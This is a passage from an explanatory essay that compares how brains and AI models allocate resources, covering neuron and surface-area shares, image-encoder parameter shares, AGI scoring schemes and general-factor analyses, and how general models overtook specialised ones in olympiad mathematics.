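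Neuroscientists have also proposed that brains specialise to save energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and activating only a few neurons for each task saves some of it. Training doesn't penalise a language model for having many active neurons, so if divisions form anyway, saving energy can't be the only cause, although it may still be one of the causes in the brain.

Han and colleagues did not measure interference, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by training networks of the same design but different sizes on the same text, then checking whether the tasks that conflict most during training are the ones that later separate. Conflicts should be more common in smaller networks, which have fewer neurons to spare. Interference also doesn't fully explain why the divisions should resemble the brain's. The resemblance may come from the tasks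 themselves, since knowing why people get angry does little to help either a brain or a network predict whether a chain will float.

Han and colleagues compare the resemblance to the separate evolution of echolocation in bats and whales, which biologists take as a sign that echolocation is a good solution to a common problem. The comparison is weaker for language models because they learn from human writing, which may reflect how people's brains divide the work of thinking about sums, objects and feelings. A network that learned only from video and from controlling a robot would be a more independent case, because human writing could not be the cause if it also developed separate parts for physical and social reasoning.

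## Do AI systems divide their resources as the brain does?

Researchers have to measure resource shares by whole parts of a brain or model. Anatomists have weighed the parts of the brain and counted their cells, and some AI developers publish the number of parameters in the part of a model that takes in images. These figures allow a rough comparison of the shares that brains and models devote to vision.

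### Mass, neurons and surface

Before 2009, textbooks usually said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, a figure nobody could trace to a measurement. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) estimated the number in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*. They turned four men's brains into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei of neurons, and counted samples under a microscope. They found 86 billion neurons on average. Only 19 per cent were in the cortex, although the cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass.

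The table adds their results for other cells, from BioNumbers' *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, and a measurement of surface area described below.

| What is counted | Cortex | Cerebellum | Rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Neurons | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| Other cells | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| Surface of the two folded sheets | 56% | 44% | not applicable |

The cortex is by far the largest part of the brain by mass, but the cerebellum has far more neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, gives the cortex 16 billion neurons in 1,233 grams and the cerebellum 69 billion in 154 grams, so a gram of cerebellum holds about 34 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex. Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and have only about four inputs each, whereas a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands. The cortex therefore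 probably has more connections in total.

Surface area is split more evenly between the cerebellum and the cortex. In *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area* (2020), Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues scanned a preserved cerebellum finely enough to follow its smallest folds. Flattened out, it would cover 1,590 square centimetres, against about 2,038 for the cortex, which has roughly eight times the volume. The result depends heavily on the resolution of the scan. When the researchers blurred their images from 0.19 to 0.5 millimetres, the cerebellum's measured surface area fell by half.

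The brain's total number of neurons is less certain than the popular figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that because the estimate came from only four brains, the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, found an average of 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original estimate. The dispute matters less for each part's share of the neurons than for the total, since an error that changed every part's count by the same proportion would leave the shares unchanged.

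These are shares of regions, not of subfunctions. Vision is the subfunction with the best estimates. Van Essen's *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex* provisionally assigned 27 per cent of the human cortex's surface to vision, 8 per cent to hearing, 7 per cent to touch and 7 per cent to movement. The remaining half mostly serves thought, emotion and language. Twenty years later, Sereno, Sood and Huang's *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* (2022) reported that regions containing an orderly map of the visual field, of sound frequencies or of the body covered 47 per cent of the cortex, close to the 49 per cent total of Van Essen's four figures.

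Vision's share of the whole brain again depends on the unit. The cortex has 82 per cent of the brain's mass but only 19 per cent of its neurons. If visual cortex, which makes up 27 per cent of the cortex, is as heavy and as densely packed as the rest, it has about 22 per cent of the brain's mass and about 5 per cent of its neurons. The back of the cortex, where most early visual processing happens, is more densely packed. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, sliced one hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman into 101 sections and found that the rear zone had 23 per cent of the grey matter but 33 per cent of the neurons. That would raise vision's share of the brain's neurons by a percentage point or two. Neither share includes the parts of the cerebellum and the deeper brain that also help people see.

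### What sets the shares?

If intelligence needed a particular division of resources, we would expect AI to develop a similar one. But the human brain's division could instead be a by-product of how brains grow, or an adaptation to how our ancestors lived.

Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington argued for the first of these explanations in 1995. They analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals, and found that overall brain size accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in the sizes of brain parts. The main exceptions were parts connected with smell. They attributed the pattern to the order in which an embryo produces neurons, which is much the same in all mammals. The cells that give rise to neurons keep dividing until their part of the brain is due to form, so parts that form late start with more of these cells.

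For example, suppose that the number of cells doubles with each division, and that in a small brain an early part forms after 10 divisions and a late part after 12. The late part then starts with four times as many cells as the early part (2¹² against 2¹⁰). If the schedule is 50% longer in a larger species, the parts form after 15 and 18 divisions, and the late part starts with eight times as many. The late part's share has grown even though selection did not favour that part in particular. The cortex forms late, so a large brain would have a large cortex whatever the animal used it for.

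Robert Barton and Paul Harvey replied in 2000 that evolution can also enlarge parts of the brain separately, which biologists call mosaic evolution. After allowing for the size of the rest of the brain, they found that the neocortex (the bulk of the cortex) was about five times larger in primates than in insect-eating mammals. They also found that strongly connected parts had changed size together, independently of other parts, as we would expect if evolution had acted on individual systems, such as vision, rather than on the whole brain.

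The two findings are compatible, because a rule can account for 96 per cent of the variation and still be substantially wrong about individual species. Suppose the neocortex varies ten-thousandfold in volume across a set of species. A rule that predicts its volume from brain size could be wrong by a factor of two for every species and still account for nearly all of that variation. But doubling the neocortex could matter a great deal to the animal.

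The choice of measure has also caused disagreements. Herculano-Houzel describes two readings of the same data on the cortex and the cerebellum. As brains get larger, the cortex's share of brain volume rises while the cerebellum's stays about the same, which some researchers took as evidence that the two evolved separately. Others saw that the absolute volumes of both increase together and concluded that they evolved in coordination. Her own counts support coordination, since species with more neurons in the cortex generally have more in the cerebellum.

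Animals that live very differently from people split their neurons between the cerebellum and cortex in a similar way. In five species of hoofed mammal, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* found an average of 82 per cent of neurons in the cerebellum and 15 per cent in the cortex. Elephants are an exception. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, with 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum. The researchers suggest that this concentration is related to the elephant's senses and movements.

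Within the cortex, the shares vary much more, often in ways that fit an animal's habits. Mice rely on their whiskers, and areas for touch contain 24.8 per cent of the neurons in a mouse's cortex, according to *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*. In macaque monkeys, Van Essen estimates that vision takes 52 per cent of the cortex, about twice the human share. The primary visual area, which receives most of the signals from the eyes, takes 13 per cent of the cortex in macaques and 2.2 per cent in people.

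Visual cortex takes up a smaller share of the cortex in people than in macaques, but people see about as well. On Van Essen's figures, a macaque has about 50 square centimetres of visual cortex in each hemisphere and a person has more than 250. The rest of our cortex has grown even more, so the visual share has fallen although the visual area has increased.

Scientists still disagree about whether people have unusual brain proportions for a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that our ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is as expected for a primate, and not at the top of the range. In contrast, *How good is the macaque monkey model of the human brain?* reports that our neocortex is 35 per cent larger than expected for a primate brain of our size. The prefrontal cortex, at the front, takes up 28.5 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 11.3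 per cent in macaques. Ribeiro and colleagues found only 7.6 per cent of cortical neurons in the prefrontal region, but they drew its boundary much further forward.

Neither explanation of the brain's shares gives much reason to expect the same shares in AI. An artificial network doesn't grow from an embryo, so a growth schedule can't set its proportions. And if the shares follow from an animal's way of life, a system that mostly reads text and writes code should have different ones. AI might come closer to the human shares if it had to do everything a human body does, with similar resources, but even then an engineer could add computation for one job without having to fit it inside a skull.

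The size of a brain part is also a poor guide to how hard it would be to design. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* gives the example of the primary visual area, which has about 200 million neurons but may need no more genetic instructions than a much smaller part.

### Living with different proportions

A trait that varies widely among intelligent people can't be essential to intelligence. Han and colleagues make this argument about which side of the brain handles language, and it applies equally to amounts of tissue. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, describes three studies in which the number of neurons in the cortex differed between people by 100 per cent or more. However, the shares devoted to particular subfunctions may vary less than these total amounts.

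In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned the brains of six adults who had had one hemisphere removed between the ages of three months and eleven years to stop severe epilepsy. The remaining hemisphere had the usual networks, with normal connections within each network and stronger than normal connections between networks. All six adults had good language skills.

Losing a hemisphere removes half of the cortex, or about 8 billion neurons. That is about two fifths of the brain's mass but less than a tenth of its neurons. If the cerebellum stays intact, its share of the brain's neurons rises from 80 to 88 per cent. The division of the cortex among subfunctions can also change. Language normally depends mostly on the left hemisphere, but a young child who loses that hemisphere can usually develop language in the right one, which then has to support language in addition to its other functions.

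Kliemann's patients had recovered unusually well. Many people who have this operation have an intellectual disability, often because of the disease that made surgery necessary, and most lose half their field of vision and fine control of one hand. So these six recoveries don't show that the missing tissue was useless.

In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described an even more extreme case, a 24-year-old woman in China born without a cerebellum, which in most people contains four fifths of all neurons. She had not walked unaided until she was seven, and she had an unsteady gait, slurred speech and a mild mental impairment, but she could talk and had a family. *Small but Mighty* argues that the cerebellum contributes to thought as well as movement, and her impairments are consistent with that. But a person can clearly reason and speak without anything like the usual division of neurons between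 cerebellum and cortex.

Neuron counts may not predict ability very well. Herculano-Houzel thinks the absolute number of neurons explains differences between species better than brain size or proportions do, but *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence as ambiguous even for primates, the group whose cognition scientists have studied most. If the absolute number does matter most, a developer has more reason to enlarge a network than to copy the brain's proportions.

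### How much of a model is for vision?

Many general models that accept images have a separate image encoder, a smaller network that cuts a picture into patches and turns them into lists of numbers. The main network then processes these lists along with the words of the user's question. The encoder's share of the model's total parameters is the nearest equivalent to the share of the brain devoted to vision.

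Developers have published the necessary figures for three families of open models: Gemma 3 from Google (March 2025), InternVL3.5 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory (August 2025) and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (January 2026).

| Model | Image encoder | Whole model | Encoder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.5 billion | 38.4 billion | 14.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.417 billion | 4.3 billion | 9.7% |
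| Gemma 3 27B | 0.417 billion | 27.4 billion | 1.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 billion | about 1,000 billion | 0.04% |

All four shares are below the 27 per cent of the human cortex that serves vision, and the largest is more than 300 times the smallest, so there is no sign of a common proportion. The two Gemma models have the same encoder, and its share is lower in the larger model only because Google enlarged the rest. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each piece of text or image, and its encoder's share of those is a little over 1 per cent.

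The comparison has serious limits. A parameter is more like a connection between neurons than a neuron, and the brain's 27 per cent is a share of surface area. The main network also processes images, because it has to relate the encoder's output to the question. Fuyu-8B, a model the company Adept released in 2023, has no image encoder. It feeds patches almost directly into the main network, so its share on this measure is practically zero, but it can answer questions about pictures.

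The brain also has separate neurons for the top left and the bottom right of the visual field, whereas an encoder applies the same parameters to every patch of a picture. Counting computation instead of parameters accounts for this reuse. Gemma 3 resizes a picture to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches (64 × 64). For each patch, the encoder performs roughly one multiplication for each of its 417 million parameters, or 1.7 trillion in total. It then condenses the result into 256 lists of numbers. In the 27B model, the main network uses about 25.6 billion parameters to process each list, which takes another 6.6 trillion multiplications.

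The encoder therefore does about a fifth of the computation needed to take in a picture, although it has only 1.5 per cent of the parameters. The true share is somewhat higher, because this estimate leaves out the step in which the encoder compares patches with one another. A fifth is close to the brain's share only by coincidence, because the encoder's share depends on what people ask the model to do. If the user adds a text of about 1,000 word pieces, the main network has nearly five times as much to process and the encoder's share falls to 5 per cent. An adult's visual cortex, by contrast, stays nearly the same size whatever the person is doing.

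### Systems built on the brain's plan

The whole brain architecture programme deliberately copies the brain's wiring diagram, with one module for each part. In 2022 Akira Taniguchi, Ayako Fukawa and Yamakawa used this approach to propose a model of the hippocampus and neighbouring regions that could help a robot work out where it is. The programme has produced descriptions and models of individual circuits, but not a complete system with general abilities. So it has not yet tested its main assumption, that modules will work together as a mind if they are connected like the parts of the brain.

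LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design that copies the brain's division of labour but not its wiring. Of its six modules, a perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts what would happen after each possible action. A cost module rates how bad each predicted outcome would be, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the other five to the task. LeCun compares the memory to the hippocampus and part of the cost module to the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. He proposes one adjustable world model instead of one per task, so that the system has to learn about, say, falling objects only once.

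He doesn't specify how large each module should be, and nobody has built the whole design. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) has versions of some of the modules. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then trained a predictor on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, the software predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the first move of the best sequence, and plans again. In laboratories that weren't in its training data, it picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. About 1 billion of its parameters are for perception and 300 million for prediction, so vision takes up around three quarters of the system. Vision takes up 1.5 per cent of Gemma 3 27B, which also needs parameters for subjects such as French grammar and tax law.

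*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2026) copies the brain's broad networks inside a language model. The researchers replaced each layer of a small trained model with four copies, called experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first trained each expert on a small set of examples from its domain, then trained a router that sends each word to one expert per layer, and finally trained everything together on a much larger set of general instructions. The experts stayed specialised after this general training. Removing the logic expert, for instance, greatly reduced the model's scores on mathematics. The full model did as well as comparable models without such experts, or better. But the experts are all the same size, so the model does not reproduce the brain's proportions.

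Brain emulation is the only one of these approaches that would reproduce the brain's proportions automatically. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. More than half of the fly's neurons are in its optic lobes, which process vision, so vision takes up a far larger share of the simulation's neurons than of a person's.

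Simulations of mammals are larger but less exact. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from general data about mouse cells and wiring, not from a map of one animal's connections, and it doesn't behave like a mouse. A human brain has thousands of times as many neurons. If someone emulated one, the emulation would have human proportions because its makers copied them, whether or not intelligence requires them.

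## Are AI's abilities in the same proportions as a person's?

An AI's ability profile could match a person's no matter how the AI divides its resources. To check whether it does, a tester has to choose which abilities to measure and how to compare the AI's scores with a person's. Psychologists have worked on similar problems for more than a century, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

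### Ten abilities, two models

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most designers of clinical intelligence tests now follow. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities (such as linking two unrelated words in memory) at the bottom, fewer broad abilities in the middle, and general intelligence at the top.

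Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten broad abilities worth ten points each, so that a score of 100 represents a well-educated adult. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
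| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding words, sounds and pictures in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
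| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total score is more than double GPT-4's, but none of the 30 extra points came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. The gap between the best and worst abilities grew from eight points to ten, so the profile did not become more even.

Khoja, who helped write the definition, examined the missing points with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They report that GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent on part of a test of spatial reasoning where people average 88.9 per cent. Leading models also did 15 to 40 points better on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern puzzle, when they read a description of the shapes instead of looking at them. Some of the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning may therefore reflect poor vision. Poor vision also lowers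 the score for working memory, which includes remembering pictures and finding one's way around. One weakness can lower a model's scores under three headings, so the ten scores need not correspond to ten separate parts.

The scoring also can't show how far an AI exceeds people, because no ability can earn more than ten points. GPT-5 knows far more facts than any one adult, yet it gets nine points for knowledge. Two systems could both score 100 even if one had human proportions and the other had a barely adequate memory but did arithmetic a million times faster than a person.

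The list of abilities is itself biased. Factor analysis works from differences between people, so it can't detect a skill that everyone has to the same degree, however much of the brain that skill uses. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately exclude movement and touch, so their score omits the cerebellum's best-known job. They weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, not because each uses an equal share of the brain's resources.

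### How the average decides the verdict

The total AGI score of 57 per cent is the arithmetic mean of the scores for ten abilities. A system that scored 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 per cent on the tenth would therefore have a total of 90 per cent. If the total were a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, the same system would score zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an ordinary average lets strengths hide serious failures. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a system with one very weak ability may be unable to make much use of the others. Fourati therefore raises each score to an adjustable power, *p*, takes the mean, and raises the result to the power 1/*p*. Lowering *p* gives weak scores more influence. If a system scores 90 per cent on one ability and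 10 per cent on another, the result is 50 per cent when *p* is 1 (the arithmetic mean), 30 per cent as *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 per cent when *p* is −1 (the harmonic mean).

Fourati averages the results over all values of the exponent *p* from −1 to 1. On this average, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

These figures depend on a technical choice that has little to do with ability. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero. The formula avoids this by replacing any zero with one millionth, so Fourati reports 16 per cent. Replacing it with one thousandth would give about 31 per cent, and with one trillionth about 4 per cent. The differences between these three replacements are too small for any memory test to measure. The 24 per cent is an average that includes the geometric mean, so it depends on the same choice.

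Fourati's method is very sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage alone improved from 0 to 30 per cent, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 per cent. Whether that is reasonable depends on the job. An assistant that answers unrelated questions hardly needs to store memories, whereas one that replaces an employee for a year needs to do so every day. As a general definition of intelligence, the method is also awkward when applied to people, because Henry Molaison's memory loss alone would bring his score close to zero.

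### What newer models have changed

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026. Other tests suggest that on-the-spot reasoning has improved a lot since those models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World, though people could solve every game.

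In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored up to 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's moves with those of about 500 members of the public. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in this way for longer.

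Astra's result also depended on memory. It scored 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but at most 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it wrote. Within a game, it invented a compact notation for objects and rules. It did not build on that notation in later tasks, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Astra can therefore learn a new game faster than most people but doesn't accumulate experience as they do, so it still has the weakness for which GPT-5 scored zero.

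Khoja estimated a 50 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, some company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent on the ten abilities. He thought ordinary engineering could close most of the gaps, but that lasting memory needed a breakthrough. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he said newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

ARC Prize does not regard success on its test as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the test measures only one part of human intelligence, the ability to solve new problems efficiently.

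Combining scores from separate tests does not produce a profile either. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 97.6 per cent for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Most people would get almost nothing right on FrontierMath, while many could do a good part of OSWorld. The 25-point difference between Astra's scores therefore greatly understates how much stronger it is in mathematics than in computer use, relative to a person.

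*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes scoring AI against people on ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, a tester would give the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the percentage of people the AI beat. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues don't combine the results into a single score.

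The proposal is still only a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also want to test each system with its built-in tools. That is a sensible way to judge a product, but it doesn't show what one network can do without those tools.

### Do abilities rise and fall together?

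People are also better at some things than others, so an AI's abilities are in different proportions from a person's only if they are uneven in a way that people's rarely are. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He suggested that a single general ability, which psychologists call *g*, explains this.

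To measure how strong the tendency is, a researcher can find the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. If there are five tests and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the best combination accounts for 60 per cent of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would still account for 20 per cent, because any single test accounts for a fifth of the variation. In people, the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

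This lets us estimate how unusual GPT-5's profile would be in a person. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5 and follow the usual bell curve, someone who beats 99 per cent of people at one will on average beat about 88 per cent at the other. Only about one in 36,000 such people would be in the bottom 1 per cent at the other. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that in people usually means a brain injury.

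Across AI models, though, scores on different tests rise and fall together at least as much as they do across people. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study of 591 models, in which one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75 per cent for 156 models and ten tests. Krakauer's own figure is 90 per cent, for 19 models and five tests. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that one component captured about half the variation in a broader collection of tests.

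Not every study finds a single factor. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 between comprehension and the other two, so the three are not independent. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts between studies partly to the choice of tests, since a factor analysis can only find abilities that have been tested.

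A strong general factor can arise without one general mechanism in the models. Newer models are usually larger and better trained, so they beat older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still high. But models released at the same time also differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and seats than cheap ones, though these are separate parts.

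The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores could correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A general factor would then account for about 60 per cent of the variation across five such tests, as much as in people, though no skill is general. The networks described in section four, with small specialised cores and many shared neurons, could produce a similar pattern.

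Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why AI models' scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and all the scores rise because customers want all the abilities. Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in a smaller component of the scores, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were unusually good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. Epoch AI considers this only weak evidence. A better test would be a task unlike anything in the training data, but outsiders rarely know what those data contain.

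Krakauer, one of the researchers Kilov was answering, thinks models are becoming more specialised. The general factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. But he acknowledges that the later group has only four models, far too few to establish a trend. He also found that after he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative, which he interprets as specialised abilities that the general factor had masked. These negative correlations are mostly a result of the arithmetic. Removing a model's overall level from its five scores leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24.

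Even a perfect general factor would not mean that AI's abilities were in human proportions. If three models scored 60, 75 and 90 on a knowledge test and 10, 25 and 40 on visual puzzles, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 1, but every model would be 50 points worse at the puzzles. If most people scored 30 on the knowledge test and 95 on the puzzles, the models' scores on both tests could keep rising together without ever matching a person's profile.

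### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think we should expect AI's mix of abilities to stay unlike ours. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Evolution prepared people for some goals and environments, while AI has a different structure and history, so its strengths and weaknesses should be different too. An AI could therefore become far more capable than people without first going through a humanlike stage. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange".

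Like Kelly, they hold that intelligence has many dimensions, and they conclude that any single ranking is arbitrary. A total score depends on how much weight each kind of task gets, and different but equally reasonable weights might reverse the order. If one system scores 80 on language and 40 on vision, and another scores 40 on language and 80 on vision, which one counts as more intelligent depends on the weights. But a third system that scored 90 on both would rank first whatever the weights, as with Felten's baseball players.

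Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about odd errors is more persuasive. Image-recognition programs can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no person would notice, and critics have concluded that such programs don't understand what they see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't, and nobody takes this as evidence that people lack general intelligence. A strange failure is evidence of one blind spot, and finding out how many others there are takes a wide range of tests. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score is weak evidence of an AI's other abilities, because the evidence linking IQ scores to wider abilities comes from studies of people.

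Strange errors still matter to anyone who relies on the system. Huxiu reports that Astra could work on its own for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

The best reply to the claim about rankings is that different abilities are strongly correlated across AI models, so changing the weight given to each ability will mostly reorder models that were already close. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different tests produce, and 0.68 even between tests from different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

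A single scale is also useful for comparing models released years apart, since a test that was hard for an old model may be too easy to measure a new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index creates such a scale by combining many overlapping tests. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162. The evaluator METR separately measures how long a task a model can complete. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the index predicted these lengths better than a typical single test did, even though they are not part of the index.

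The order of scores on such a scale means more than the size of the gaps between them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Claude Fable 5 is clearly ahead of GPT-4, but the 36-point gap doesn't show how many times more capable it is.

The single scale works much less well once it includes people. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to the data on models. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both. A version with four scales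 predicted scores withheld from its data much more accurately than a version with one.

By late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every group of people on the scale for scientific knowledge. On a test of chemistry knowledge, for example, the best model scored 81 per cent and experts in the field scored 43 per cent. The best models were about level with skilled non-specialists on the scale for long practical tasks. They had probably passed average people, but not experts, on the scale for abstract puzzles. The fourth scale covers older question-answering tests that nobody had run on the newest models.

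The order is more certain than the exact positions. The Lab had results for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, so it had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. In four of its ten runs, the best models ranked below average people on abstract puzzles. The analysis also predates Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models may close the gap in puzzles sooner than the Lab forecast, which was 2027 for experts and 2028 for the top performers. None of the four scales measures whether a system remembers next month what it learned today, so a model could outscore the best people on all of them and still lack this ability, which almost every person has.

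## Have general models replaced specialised ones?

Specialised systems, which do little besides one job, are still the best at exact arithmetic and matching faces. In olympiad mathematics, more general systems overtook them within about a year.

### Mathematics and forecasting

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems. In July 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total.

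In July 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general model, scored 35, which met the gold-medal standard. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. But Google had prepared it for the contest with extra training in proving theorems and a collection of good solutions. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35, according to three former medallists whom OpenAI asked to grade it. The company Harmonic announced that its specialised system, based on Lean, had also solved five of the six problems, matching the general models.

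By 2026 general models were producing new mathematics. Someone using Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The proof checker Lean remains useful. OpenAI included a version for Lean when it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

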